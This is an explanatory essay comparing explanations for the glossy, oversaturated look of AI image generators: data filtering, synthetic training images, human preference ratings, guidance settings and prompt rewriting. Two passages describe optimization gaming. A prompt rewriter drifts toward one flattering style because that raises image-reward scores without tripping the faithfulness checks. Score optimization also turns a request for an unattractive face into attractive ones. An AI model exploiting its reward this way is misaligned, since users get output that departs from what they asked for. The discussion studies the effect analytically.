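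Dai and colleagues showed raters pairs of images without the prompts and asked which was more appealing. Five people judged each pair. On 1,600 prompts from a standard test set, raters preferred the finetuned model 82.9% of the time and the pretrained one 15.4% of the time, with the rest ties. On 2,100 prompts based on what real users ask for, the figures were 91.2% and 7.9%. Raters also preferred Emu to SDXL, then Stability AI's leading public generator, 68.4% of the time on the first set and 71.3% on the second.

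Before finetuning, the model won 24.8% of comparisons with SDXL. Finetuning on 100 images raised this to 60.3%, on 1,000 to 63.2% and on 2,000 to 67.0%, so the first hundred provided more than four-fifths of the improvement. Dai and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model could already make such pictures, and that finetuning only restricts it to them. A hundred photographs could hardly teach a generator much about the world, but they could steer it toward one of its existing styles.

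Gwern attributes the same kind of narrowing to preference tuning, but here it occurred without a reward model or any comparison of the generator's own images. Dai and colleagues report no loss in the range of subjects the model could draw, but they measured only visual appeal and how well images matched their prompts, so their results don't rule out a loss of variety in style.

Emu's finetuning used batches of 64 images for up to 15,000 steps, so the model could have seen each of the 2,000 pictures about 480 times. The researchers stopped there, although the training error was still falling, because longer training would have made the model worse at drawing a wide range of things.

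The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about gloss. Dai and colleagues did not measure saturation, blur or skin texture, so the claim that the winning images were glossier is an inference from the guidelines. They also changed the training noise so that the model could produce high-contrast images more easily, and changed it more during finetuning than before. Some of Emu's contrast may have come from this change rather than from the 2,000 photographs.

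Finetuning doesn't have to produce gloss either. Dai and colleagues expect the method to work for other aesthetics too, so the look should depend on which pictures the developer chooses. For LongCat-Image, Meituan's experts selected real photographs by composition, lighting, colour and emotional expression, but photorealism was an explicit goal.

### AI-made images in the training set

Developers agree most that AI-made images in the training data are harmful. Krea kept them out of pretraining for Krea 2 because they bias a generator's output and, being so easy to learn, limit its quality. In AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (2026), Sangwu Lee said that synthetic data is "so sticky" that a generator trained on it soon has the aesthetic of ChatGPT or Nano Banana, Google's image model. Training on another model's output is therefore a quick way to get a good generator,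 but its images will look like the other model's.

Meituan links AI-made images more directly to the glossy look. In its experiments, a small fraction of them in the training data gave the generator's output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. Meituan also noticed that the generator improved faster at first but settled too early on a narrow range of results, which limited how realistic later finetuning could make its images. This fits Krea's observation that AI-made images are easy to learn. A smooth cheek has less detail to reproduce than one with pores and fine hairs, so a generator can reduce its training error on it more quickly.

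Several other teams remove AI-made images for related reasons. *LPM* (2026), about a system for restoring damaged video, reports that many generated images have overly smooth surfaces and too little random fine detail, and that training on them may teach a model synthetic textures. Tencent discarded entire sources that contained a high proportion of AI-made images. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes a classifier that removes AI-made images because hidden artifacts may limit quality. Google filtered out such images for its generator *Imagen 3* (2024) so that the model would not learn their artifacts and biases.

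The number of similar reports makes the effect credible, but its size remains unclear. Krea and Meituan give no figures for their findings, and neither says what counts as a small proportion. Rival developers may also have copied the precaution from one another without testing it themselves.

Filtering is also imperfect. Lee calls Krea's classifier "somewhat" reliable and says that developers train on two to ten billion images. If 1% of five billion images were AI-made and a classifier caught 90% of them, five million would remain, or about 0.1% of the training set. It isn't clear whether that is enough to affect the look of a model's images.

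Developers also use AI-made images in some stages of training. Krea's model card for Krea 2 lists synthetic data among the training material, and Lee and colleagues describe using synthetic image pairs in preference tuning. Meituan writes that it removed all AI-made images from the first two stages of training, but the same report describes adding a small proportion of synthetic images of rare subjects in the second. Meituan also used AI-made images in finetuning, after experts checked them by hand, because their consistent style helps the model quickly learn to produce what people prefer. This is probably a sensible way to improve a generator, but the same consistency could help spread a shared style.

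Leakage of generated images into training data can pass on the glossy look, but it can't explain how the look began, because some generator had to make the first glossy images. It better explains why images from different companies' generators look alike.

### Is filtering a form of preference optimization?

The main objection to the data explanation is that human preferences shaped the data too. The LAION predictor was trained on people's ratings, so a developer who keeps only high-scoring images is selecting for what those people liked. On this view, filtering is a mild form of preference optimization done before training.

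The mathematics supports the comparison. Suppose p(x) is the share of image x in the original pool, s(x) is its predicted score and t is the threshold. After filtering, the share becomes

p′(x) = p(x) / P(s ≥ t) if s(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

where P(s ≥ t) is the fraction of the pool that passes. Preference tuning multiplies each image's probability by a factor that grows smoothly with its reward, and filtering multiplies it by either zero or a constant. A higher threshold has roughly the effect of a weaker penalty in tuning.

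A small preference for glossy images can greatly increase their share of the training data, but only if the filter is very strict. Suppose 10% of the portraits in a pool are glossy. Scores for glossy and natural portraits follow bell curves of equal width, but the glossy average is half a standard deviation higher. A threshold at the natural average keeps 69% of the glossy portraits and 50% of the natural ones, which raises the glossy share only to 13%. A threshold three standard deviations above the natural average keeps 0.62% of the glossy portraits and 0.13% of the natural ones, which raises the glossy share to 34%.

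Filtering can only select from existing pictures, whereas a generator under tuning can produce new ones that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Filtering can still favour the predictor's mistakes, because the highest-scoring images will include many that it overrates. This is a real risk with a predictor whose AI-made training images mostly had one rating each. But overoptimization involves continually pushing the score upwards, which a developer cannot do by filtering.

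The objection is even stronger for Emu. Its developers chose the finetuning images using likes and two rounds of human selection, so they were clearly optimizing for human preference, even though they did no preference tuning. AI-made images can also carry the results of an earlier generator's tuning. If any of these is the main source of the glossy look, the preference-tuning stage is not to blame, but the look still comes from choosing what people like. That would not show that the choosing had gone too far, and in Emu's case it apparently had not, since raters overwhelmingly preferred the result.

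### Photographs that were polished before any filter

Defenders of the data explanation can reply that much photography on the web is already polished before developers collect it. Professional photographers light their subjects carefully, retouch skin and blur distracting backgrounds. A generator that learned accurately from their pictures would reproduce the polish even if nobody had filtered or rated anything. Adobe's suggestion that the look comes partly from the training images is consistent with this.

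The audit by Taylor and colleagues gives the reply some support, since shops and stock-photo agencies such as Getty Images were prominent among the leading sources in LAION's larger selection. But the top 25 sites supplied only about a third of the images, all the images had already scored at least 4.5, and the audit didn't measure how polished they were. Krea's results support the reply somewhat better, because its checkpoints were oversaturated before finetuning even though the company had avoided selecting pretraining images for beauty.

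Captions that leave out polish could explain why it becomes the default. In the talk published by AI Engineer, Lee gave the example of photographs of framed paintings on white walls. Krea's captioning model described each painting but often left out the frame or the wall. A generator trained on these pairs then tended to show any painting a user requested on a white wall. Krea couldn't fix the captions reliably, so it removed such images or used fewer of them.

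The same thing could happen with gloss. If the caption for a retouched portrait is "a woman smiling in a park", with no mention of the retouching or the blurred trees, the generator learns that this is what a woman smiling in a park looks like. Users could still get plainer styles by asking for them, provided the captions for plainer photographs mentioned their style. Gloss could become the default this way even if nobody had preferred it during training.

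Human preferences still influence the training data, because photographers retouch portraits partly to please the people who buy them. But a developer who trains a model on those portraits along with everything else on the web hasn't optimized for that taste. The glossy look would then come from commercial photography, and its popularity would depend on whether the public still likes what photographers have been selling.

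## The case that people like the look

Photographers retouch portraits because retouched portraits sell, and companies may ship glossy generators for the same reason. On this view, the look shows that optimization succeeded. Developers asked people which pictures they preferred, most chose the bright, tidy, flattering ones, and developers built generators that make them. Emu's raters strongly preferred the finetuned model's images, as this view predicts. Critics of the look may have unusual tastes or see far more AI images than most people do.

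The idea that people like the look is compatible with explanations based on preference tuning and training data, but not with the claim of over-optimization. The case for it depends on whether people prefer these traits and whether the choices developers collect reflect what people want from a generator.

### Experiments on colourful photographs

Researchers found a taste for unrealistically strong colour long before AI images existed. In *Naturalness and image quality*, de Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya (1995) altered photographs of natural scenes by multiplying either the hue angle or the chroma (roughly, the strength of a colour) of every pixel by a constant. Ten people rated the quality and naturalness of each version. Both ratings fell when the hues moved away from the original. When the chroma changed, the two ratings mostly moved together, but with a small, consistent gap. People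 preferred pictures that were more colourful and, by their own ratings, somewhat unnatural.

A later experiment shows how small this gap can be. In *Influence of Chroma variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images*, Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues tested twenty people in 2009, nine of them Philips Research employees. They multiplied the chroma of two scenes by six values between 0.4 and 1.8, and displayed each version both flat and with stereoscopic depth. Quality ratings were highest at 1.2 and naturalness ratings at 1.0, the original. Both fell at 1.8. The gap was statistically significant only for the versions with depth, and even there it was tiny. For flat pictures, which are what image generators make, this experiment alone is weak evidence of a taste for unnatural colour, although the peaks fell in the same places as before.

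Kuijsters and colleagues think stronger colour makes a picture more useful because it separates objects from one another, even though it also makes the picture less lifelike. This fits earlier experiments with black-and-white photographs, in which people preferred more contrast than they considered natural. Shifting all the colours towards a warmer or cooler white doesn't separate objects, and it lowered both ratings. If the explanation is right, GPT-Image-1's yellow cast is just a defect, whereas people like high contrast and saturation up to a point.

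An ordinary photograph may already be close to that point. In *Subjective matters*, a review of this research, Fedorovskaya and de Ridder (2013) write that naturalness limits how far extra colour can improve a picture. In the experiments they describe, a moderate increase in colour raised both quality and naturalness in every scene but one, a professional portrait that was already highly saturated. Kumakura, Schmid and colleagues (2019) also found that people's preference between the original and a more saturated version depended on the original's chroma.

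These results support a preference for slightly more colour than a typical photograph has. They don't show that people want as much colour as the most saturated AI images have. A generator that matched this preference would produce moderately saturated images, so if one goes well beyond that, something other than ordinary taste in colour is probably responsible.

The review also covers older research on film, which found that people prefer certain distortions in the colour of skin, sky and grass. In one case, the preferred colour for white people's skin was close to the colour people remembered and clearly different from the real one. This fits the idea that viewers like an idealized face, but none of these experiments tested waxy texture or background blur.

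### Photo filters and engagement

Photo apps provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Why We Filter Our Photos and How It Impacts Engagement*, Bakhshi, Shamma and colleagues (2015) analysed 7.6 million photographs uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr from the Flickr app or Instagram in 2012 and 2013. Both apps offered filters, which change a photograph's colours, contrast or exposure. After the researchers controlled for followers, tags, account age and traffic to the user's page, filtered photographs had 21% more views and 45% more comments than unfiltered ones.

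Bakhshi and colleagues also worked out what each filter did to a picture and estimated the effect of each kind of change. The approximate results, with their coefficients converted into percentages, are as follows.

| What the filter does | Change in views | Change in comments |
|---|---|---|
| Makes colours warmer | +6% | +26% |
| Increases exposure | +11% | +17% |
| Increases contrast | +8% | +14% |
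| Increases saturation | −2% | +7% |
| Adds signs of age, such as dust and scratches | +6% | −8% |

Warm, bright, high-contrast pictures did best, and those qualities resemble part of the glossy look. Saturation, which people complain about most in AI colour, made little difference. Yet filters that added dust and scratches, which are close to the opposite of gloss, were associated with more views. The filters that did worst tended to exaggerate their effects and lose detail in bright areas.

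The study can't show that the filters caused the extra attention. People may save filters for their best photographs, and Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the effect comes from a photograph's content. Views are also a poor measure of liking, because people have to open a picture before they can decide whether they like it.

The researchers also interviewed 15 Flickr users. Casual photographers used bold filters to make their pictures fun and distinctive. Serious hobbyists preferred mild corrections, and one of them complained that heavy effects hide the photograph. The argument over AI gloss may partly reflect the same disagreement, between people who care a lot about photography and people who want an attractive picture quickly. If so, complaints from artists and researchers are a poor guide to how many users dislike the look.

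### Developers who aimed for vivid images

Some developers have said they wanted vivid pictures. *Playground v2.5* (Li, Kamko and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator from Playground, a company with its own image-making product, and lists "vivid color and contrast" among the developers' aims.

Some of the added contrast in newer generators corrects a flaw in Stable Diffusion's training. Even the noisiest training images kept a trace of the original, and the generator learned to rely on it. That trace is missing when the generator starts from pure noise to make a new picture, so its colours came out muted, and SDXL could not produce a plain black or white image. Playground changed the noise levels so that almost nothing of the original remained at the noisiest step. A picture can therefore be more vivid than SDXL's and still be no more vivid than a photograph.

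The rest was closer to a choice about taste. Playground finetuned its generator on images it had selected through user ratings, and tried to improve pictures of people in four areas. One was "overall lighting, color, saturation, and depth-of-field", which includes several traits of the glossy look. Li and colleagues write that they chose the four areas based on how people used the product and on user feedback. This is the best evidence here that a company pursued these traits because its customers wanted them.

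Playground then tested v2.5 on its users. It showed them pairs of images made from 1,000 prompts written by real users, without naming the generators, and asked which image looked better. At least seven people judged each pair, and a generator won only if it led by at least two votes. Users favoured v2.5 over SDXL by a factor of 4.8, and also preferred it to Midjourney 5.2 and DALL-E 3.

The factor of 4.8 overstates how many users preferred v2.5, because this way of counting enlarges small majorities. With seven voters, a 4–3 split is a tie, so a generator needs five votes to win. If each user had a 60% chance of choosing v2.5 in every pair, it would win 42% of the pairs and lose only 10%, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. If 4.8 is the ratio of wins to losses, a majority of about 61% would be enough to produce it. The real majority was probably larger, because users must have agreed more about some pairs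 than others, but we can't tell from the published factor how much larger. The two generators also differed in more than colour, for example in how well they drew faces.

Besides consulting user votes, Playground monitored training by measuring how closely its images, as a group, resembled 30,000 Midjourney pictures it had filtered with an aesthetic score. A generator could do well on this measure by copying Midjourney's style, whether or not users wanted it. This is another way a look can spread between companies, even without AI-made images in the training data.

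DALL-E 3 had a setting for the same choice. Software developers could pick between a "vivid" style, which leans towards "hyper-real and dramatic images", and a "natural" one that looks less hyper-real (OpenAI, 2023). According to OpenAI's help page, the default was vivid, so OpenAI chose the dramatic style for anyone who didn't ask for the plainer one. Midjourney similarly has a "stylize" control, which sets how strongly the company's own aesthetic affects a picture.

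Only DALL-E 3 supports the two-way switch, according to OpenAI's reference guide, so the next generation lacks it. Other companies now offer more options. Adobe's *Style Presets* lists options for its Firefly generator, including dramatic lighting and black and white, each with an adjustable strength. Recraft, another image-generation company, offers photographic styles such as "HDR", "Natural light" and "Retro Snapshot", and lets users build their own style from a single reference image.

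Menus like these suggest that a sizeable group of customers wants something other than the default, but they don't show how large the group is, since many people never change a setting. A default shows what a company expects to please its users, or perhaps to look impressive in a demonstration.

### What a vote between two images measures

Raters who choose between two AI images may favour the brighter, more detailed one because it stands out next to the other. Shops often set display televisions to their brightest and most colourful settings for much the same reason, since a more restrained screen looks dull beside its neighbours. A customer who picks the most vivid television may still turn down the brightness and colour at home.

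Kuijsters and colleagues showed each image alone, with a grey screen for three seconds between images, and quality ratings still peaked above the original chroma. This counts against side-by-side viewing as the whole explanation for people's taste for strong colour. Participants did see other versions of the same scene during the session, so they could compare from memory. Even so, direct comparison seems likely to exaggerate a real preference rather than create one.

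Repetition is a more serious problem, since votes on single pairs don't measure a loss of variety. Suppose a teacher needs twenty illustrations for a history lesson. Each glossy image might win its comparison, yet the teacher might prefer a set with some plain photographs, an engraving and a rough sketch. To measure that preference, researchers would have to ask people to choose between whole sets, or between generators after a month of use.

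Raters also disagree with one another a good deal. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, a paper from Tencent, cite agreement rates of 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for HPDv2, the collection of human choices behind HPSv2. Random clicking would give 50%, so these figures look very low. They are compatible with clear majorities, however. If a share p of raters would choose one image of a pair, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability

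p² + (1 − p)²

If every pair of images split people in the same proportion, the 59.7% agreement rate in HPDv2 would mean that about 72% of people preferred the more popular image in each pair. An agreement rate of 65.7% would mean that about 78% did.

The same rate could also arise if raters agreed completely on 19% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. The 19% might contain obvious failures, such as a person with three arms, and the others might be matters of taste on which the public has no overall preference. A perfect reward model could predict only about 60% of individual votes under this pattern, compared with 72% under the first. The overall agreement rate therefore can't show whether a majority likes gloss. A researcher would need the rate for pairs that differ in gloss and in little else.

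Disagreement can also reflect stable differences between people. Fedorovskaya and de Ridder describe an experiment in which viewers rated the visual harmony of 34 simplified images. One viewer rated images with strong edge contrast lower, and another rated them higher. Edge contrast explained at least 60% of the variation in each person's ratings, but averaging their ratings would have hidden the pattern. Krea's complaint about pooled taste depends on differences of this kind, although two people are too few to show how common they are.

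The same review reports a pilot study in which five people rated how much they valued each photograph they had taken over four weeks, and four experienced judges rated the quality of the photographs. Fedorovskaya and de Ridder concluded that value and quality are different, since people will treasure a poor photograph of someone they love. A person who uses a generator to make a birthday card or a picture for a novel is in a similar position to the photographers, while a paid rater is closer to the judges.

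Personalization could test the popular-taste explanation. If most people want gloss, a generator that adapts to one user's choices should stay glossy for most users. If most personalized generators instead become plainer, or develop many different styles, the shared default was only a compromise. Gwern's Midjourney profile moved away from the default look, but someone who rates more than 5,000 images is not a typical user. Midjourney could run this test on its own records by comparing each user's default and personalized images and checking which ones the user downloads. Several months of records would also show whether people tire of the look.

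### Attractive faces

Raters can also reward something they were not supposed to judge. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), researchers at the University of Southampton asked 47 people to rank faces in groups of four. They told participants that AI had made all the faces, but two in each group were real photographs. About half the participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face for attractiveness from 0 to 100.

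The researchers compared the two real photographs in each group, since neither had flaws introduced by a generator. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006), though the tendency was stronger for aesthetics (p = 0.028). However, they rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their earlier choices.

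These p-values are evidence that the association isn't due to chance, but they don't measure how much it matters. To illustrate its possible effect, the researchers simulated a leaderboard with the participants' rankings. They matched AI-made faces with an average attractiveness of 67.9 against real ones with an average of 34.1. The AI faces finished 124 points ahead on the Elo scale, which many leaderboards use, and a lead of that size normally means winning about 67% of comparisons. When they matched more attractive real faces (63.5) against less attractive AI ones (53.7), the real faces led by only 12 points. The attractiveness gap was much smaller in the second match, so the two leads are not directly comparable. The researchers chose the matches to illustrate the problem and don't claim that real leaderboards are this distorted.

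Reward models have a similar tendency. The researchers edited 100 faces, changing one of 40 traits at a time, and measured how the scores responded. Of the 40 traits, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from four reward models, HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward, the correlation was only 0.30, and other traits correlated more strongly.

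The association was weaker in more realistic conditions. On real photographs, attractiveness had a correlation of 0.35 with HPSv3 scores and accounted for about 12% of their variation. On images from five generators, the correlations for the four most affected reward models, using the original prompts, ranged from 0.07 to 0.35.

Even a weak association can have a large effect when a generator optimizes the score. The researchers gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The faces' average attractiveness, as estimated by another model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, so raising the score moved the images away from what the prompt requested. In a related test on 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and only three from female to male, and nearly all those that changed age looked younger.

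Ranking an image higher because it shows a handsome face is a bias if raters were asked to judge fidelity, but not if they were asked which image they liked more. The people whose choices trained PickScore were told to click the image they "personally prefer". ImageReward's raters had to consider fidelity, harmlessness and how well the image matched the prompt, which may be why its scores depend less on attractiveness. So when a company tunes on PickScore and gets beautiful faces, the tuning has, in a sense, worked as intended.

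A beautiful face can have visible pores, so attractiveness is not the same as gloss. In one suggestive example from the study, four reward models scored an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with oddly shaped irises and overly smooth skin, above a less attractive one from the much newer GPT-Image-2. But a single pair can't show whether the skin or the face made the difference. The study's method would work well for testing gloss. Researchers could retouch real photographs, tell people that AI had made both versions, and ask some participants which version is more faithful and others which they prefer. If people chose the retouched version only when asked about preference, the popular-taste explanation would be stronger. If they also chose it as more faithful, developers would have reason to suspect that votes overstate the quality of glossy generators.

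### Disliking the style and disliking AI

People can object to AI images for reasons other than the glossy look. In *4 Drawbacks Of Using AI To Create Images* (December 2026), Kidwai says flatly that people don't like AI images. The examples are restaurant menus with burgers that have a "maggot-like texture", customers who find that the real food looks different, and Instagram users who call restaurant owners lazy. These complaints are about errors, deception and lack of effort. A flawless, matte, naturally lit AI burger would still attract the complaints about deception and lack of effort.

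People's choices are much less hostile to AI-made images when they don't know which ones those are. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures came from a person or from AI. The median participant was right 60% of the time. Among the 9,152 who also named a favourite and had judged it, 55.6% chose one of the 26 AI-made pictures, compared with the 52% that random choice would give. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, the figure was still 47%. In that group, four-fifths of those who chose an AI-made picture believed that a human had made it.

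This shows that people who say they dislike AI art can like particular AI-made pictures, but it isn't evidence that they like gloss. People who make AI art submitted the pictures, and the organizer removed those with obvious defects. The collection ranged from imitations of Renaissance painting to abstract and digital art, so it was far from what a generator produces by default. The participants were readers of one blog and people who found the test through it, so they may not resemble the general public.

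The same paper reviews experiments in which researchers showed people identical works with different labels. People liked a painting less, and found it less beautiful and profound, when they believed AI had made it. A survey that asks people whether they like "AI images" will therefore partly measure their feelings about AI.

The two kinds of dislike may be hard to separate. If people learn to treat smooth skin and blurred backgrounds as signs of AI, they may start to dislike those traits even in pictures they would once have enjoyed. A reward model trained on votes from 2022 would not reflect the change, and a generator tuned on it would keep producing the look that was popular then. Researchers could test for this by showing people plain and glossy versions of the same photograph, labelling both as photographs for some people and as AI-made for others. If gloss raised ratings under the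 photograph label and lowered them under the AI label, people would still like the polish itself but dislike its association with AI.

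## The case that sampling settings and prompt rewriting cause the look

The software that runs a trained generator can also make its pictures glossy. When someone requests an image, this software may rewrite the prompt, and it usually amplifies the prompt's effect at every step of drawing. A company can often change the rewriting or the amplification without retraining the model. If these two processes caused the look, developers could remove it easily, and human ratings might have little to do with it.

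### How guidance works

At each step of removing noise, the network predicts what the finished image will look like. With guidance, the software makes two predictions from the same noisy image, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. It subtracts the unprompted prediction from the prompted one, multiplies the difference by a number w, and adds the result to the unprompted prediction:

guided prediction = D(no prompt) + w × (D(prompt) − D(no prompt))

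When w is 1, the unprompted predictions cancel out and the generator uses only the prompted ones. Raising w above 1 exaggerates whatever the prompt changes about the picture. One network can make both kinds of prediction because developers leave out the captions for some of the training images.

Developers can't easily do without guidance. In *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models*, Sergievskii, Turevich and Kastryulin (2026) tested two recent generators on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right arrangement. Without guidance, the score fell from 0.655 to 0.367 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.786 to 0.346 for a small version of FLUX.2.

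A one-dimensional example shows how far guidance can overshoot. Suppose the saturation of unprompted pictures follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). For the prompt "a tropical beach", it follows N(1,1). Predicting the clean image is equivalent to knowing the slope of the log-probability, which points towards more likely pictures. For N(m,1), the slope at saturation x is m − x. It is therefore −x without the prompt and 1 − x with it, a difference of 1. Guidance combines them into

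−x + w × 1 = w − x

which is the slope for N(w,1). With w at 5, the average is five standard deviations above that of unprompted pictures. It is also four above that of beach pictures, and only about one beach picture in 30,000 would be so saturated.

In general, guidance nominally targets a density proportional to p(x|c)^w × p(x)^(1−w), where p(x|c) is the probability of image x given prompt c, and p(x) is its probability without a prompt. Real sampling only approximates this. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) shows that the usual deterministic sampler generally misses the target, although the error disappears when the two slopes differ by the same amount everywhere, as in the beach example. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) works out a case in which the error remains. If both curves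 are centred on 0, with a variance of 2 without the prompt and 1 with it, the nominal variance at w = 5 is 1/3. The sampler produces 1/16, so the pictures are much more alike than the formula implies.

Guidance can make images more uniform without any human ratings. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which the pictures for one prompt form several clusters. Guidance exaggerates what is distinctive about each cluster, but it also pulls the results towards a single image, the one the generator would make if its starting noise were zero. This pull is limited, so some variety remains. Pfrommer and colleagues also found both effects in large image generators.

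### What strong guidance does to colour

In *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024) divide the difference between the two predictions into two parts. One is a scaled copy of the prompted prediction. Adding it pushes values towards their extremes, like turning up the contrast. The other part is perpendicular to the prompted prediction when both are treated as vectors. Adding only the scaled copy raised saturation but barely improved quality, while adding only the perpendicular part improved quality without oversaturation.

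Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), shrinks the scaled copy, limits the size of each correction, and subtracts some of the corrections made in earlier steps. They measured saturation as the average of the saturation channel over all pixels and contrast as the standard deviation of brightness.

| Generator | w | Saturation, ordinary guidance | Saturation, APG | Contrast, ordinary guidance | Contrast, APG |
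|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| EDM2-XXL | 2 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| SDXL | 15 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

APG also increased variety in all five generators. The EDM2 and DiT results matter most because these research models were trained on labelled photographs to generate images of ImageNet categories, and were never tuned on human preferences. Guidance can evidently oversaturate images without preference tuning.

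It is less clear that the scaled copy is the main cause. For EDM2-S, APG reduced saturation from 0.46 to 0.33. Without the step that shrinks the scaled copy, saturation still fell to 0.37, so APG's other two changes were enough to produce most of the reduction.

The Stable Diffusion tests also used strong guidance. For comparison, *Fast and Useful* (2026), a study of generated images as training data, used a w of 5 as its guided setting for SDXL and 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Jiang and Ma's measurements suggest that such moderate guidance doesn't oversaturate images from these older models. In their tests, photographs from COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, averaged 0.33 in saturation. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 0.258 with w at 7, 0.317 at 11, 0.379 at 15 and 0.469 at 23. Images from version 2.1 also didn't become more saturated than the photographs until w reached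 15.

However, an average can miss a problem, since a picture with lurid patches and large grey areas may have the same average as a photograph. Sadat and colleagues found that ordinary guidance left many pixels at the extremes of the range.

A value of w that was harmless in Stable Diffusion 1.5 might also be too high for a newer model. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023) reports that guidance overexposes images more easily when a developer corrects the training flaw behind Stable Diffusion's muted colours. Playground made this kind of correction for v2.5. The paper proposes rescaling the guided prediction so that its values are no more spread out than those of the prompted prediction. In a visual comparison on SDXL with strong guidance, Sadat and colleagues found that rescaling left much more saturation than APG did.

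Later researchers have found other ways to correct the colours. Jiang and Ma point out that a constant w gives the noisiest steps, which largely determine layout and colour, roughly 200 times the weight of the cleanest ones. They moved most of the guidance to the middle steps, which lowered the saturation of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a w of 23 from 0.469 to 0.332, almost exactly that of the photographs. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, trace the excess saturation to low-frequency signals, meaning broad areas of colour and brightness. They report that reducing the influence of these signals helps in SDXL and three other versions of Stable Diffusion.

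These repairs don't seem to make generators much worse at following prompts. Sergievskii and colleagues compared eight alternatives with ordinary guidance and found no consistent improvement in how well images matched their prompts. APG scored 0.671 on GenEval for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 0.792 for FLUX.2, both within the margin of error of ordinary guidance. They didn't measure saturation, so their results don't count against APG as a remedy for colour. If a commercial generator still oversaturates its images, either its developer hasn't tried such a repair, its developer prefers the colours as they are, or the saturation has another cause.

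### Guidance built into the model

Ordinary guidance runs the network twice at every step. Guidance distillation avoids the second run by training a copy of the model to produce the guided prediction directly. *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (2022) describes a method that trains the copy to match the original model's two predictions, combined at randomly chosen guidance strengths. The copy receives the guidance strength as an extra input.

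FLUX.1-dev takes guidance strength as an input in this way and, as *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) notes, provides no separate unprompted prediction. APG is hard to apply to it because APG needs the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, and the model outputs only their blend. In principle, someone could run the model at two strengths and subtract one result from the other. But this would work only if the copy imitated the original accurately at both, and it would again require a second run.

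Users can instead turn the guidance strength down, which reduces the saturation but also loses the benefits of guidance. At a strength of 1, FLUX.1-dev scored only 0.36 on GenEval in *Images Talk Back* (2026), about as badly as the unguided generators that Sergievskii and colleagues tested. Turning the strength down can also help. In *Fast and Useful*, classifiers trained on generated pictures of 100 ImageNet categories reached 12.6% accuracy when FLUX.1-dev made the pictures at a strength of 3.5, and 30.6% when it made them at 1. The weakly guided pictures were probably more varied or more like photographs, but accuracy alone can't show whether their colours were plainer.

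Distillation also complicates later training. Krea had to devise a special training objective for FLUX.1 Krea because the FLUX model it started from already had guidance built in. Black Forest Labs says FLUX.1 Krea is guidance-distilled too, yet its images look plainer than FLUX.1-dev's, which suggests that built-in guidance doesn't make gloss inevitable. The plainer style doesn't seem to come from weak guidance either. Black Forest Labs' sample code for FLUX.1 Krea sets the strength at 4.5, higher than the 3.5 in the FLUX.1-dev test, though the same number may not have the same effect in both models.

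### How a rewriter adds a style

If a user types "a cat reading a book", a rewriter might expand this into a long description with an armchair, warm lamplight and softly blurred shelves. An image model that followed this description correctly would produce a warm, blurred picture, and the user might never learn that the style came from the rewriter.

To teach Krea 2's rewriter to fill in such details, Lee and colleagues used a language model to turn long captions into short, conversational prompts that left out much of the visual information. They then trained the rewriter to produce the long caption from the short prompt. When a user's prompt leaves something out, the rewriter adds details like those in the captions it learned from. Krea gave it extra examples of visually rich and artistic images, and biased it slightly towards photography for prompts that call for realism. Lee and colleagues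 say they didn't intend to impose a house style, but any selection of examples will favour some defaults over others.

Krea then trained the rewriter by reinforcement learning. The image model generated pictures from the expanded prompts, reward models scored the pictures, and separate checks tested whether each expansion was faithful to the request. These checks should catch a rewriter that turns the cat into a dog, but they are less likely to catch one that adds golden light to everything, because that doesn't contradict the request. Adding a flattering style may therefore be one of the easiest ways for a rewriter to raise its score.

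According to Lee and colleagues, the drift towards one safe style is most likely when the image rewards dominate. Krea countered this drift with a reward for variety, which used DINOv3, a model that represents images as lists of numbers, to measure how much the pictures in a group differed. Krea tried phasing this reward out but had to keep it on throughout training.

This is good evidence that a rewriter can give many unrelated requests the same style. But Krea's rewriter drifted because it was being optimized for image rewards, so the example supports the preference explanation as much as it supports prompt rewriting as a separate cause. A rewriter trained only to imitate captions would distinguish the two explanations. It could still add polish if the captions described polished pictures, but there would be no reward training to increase that polish further.

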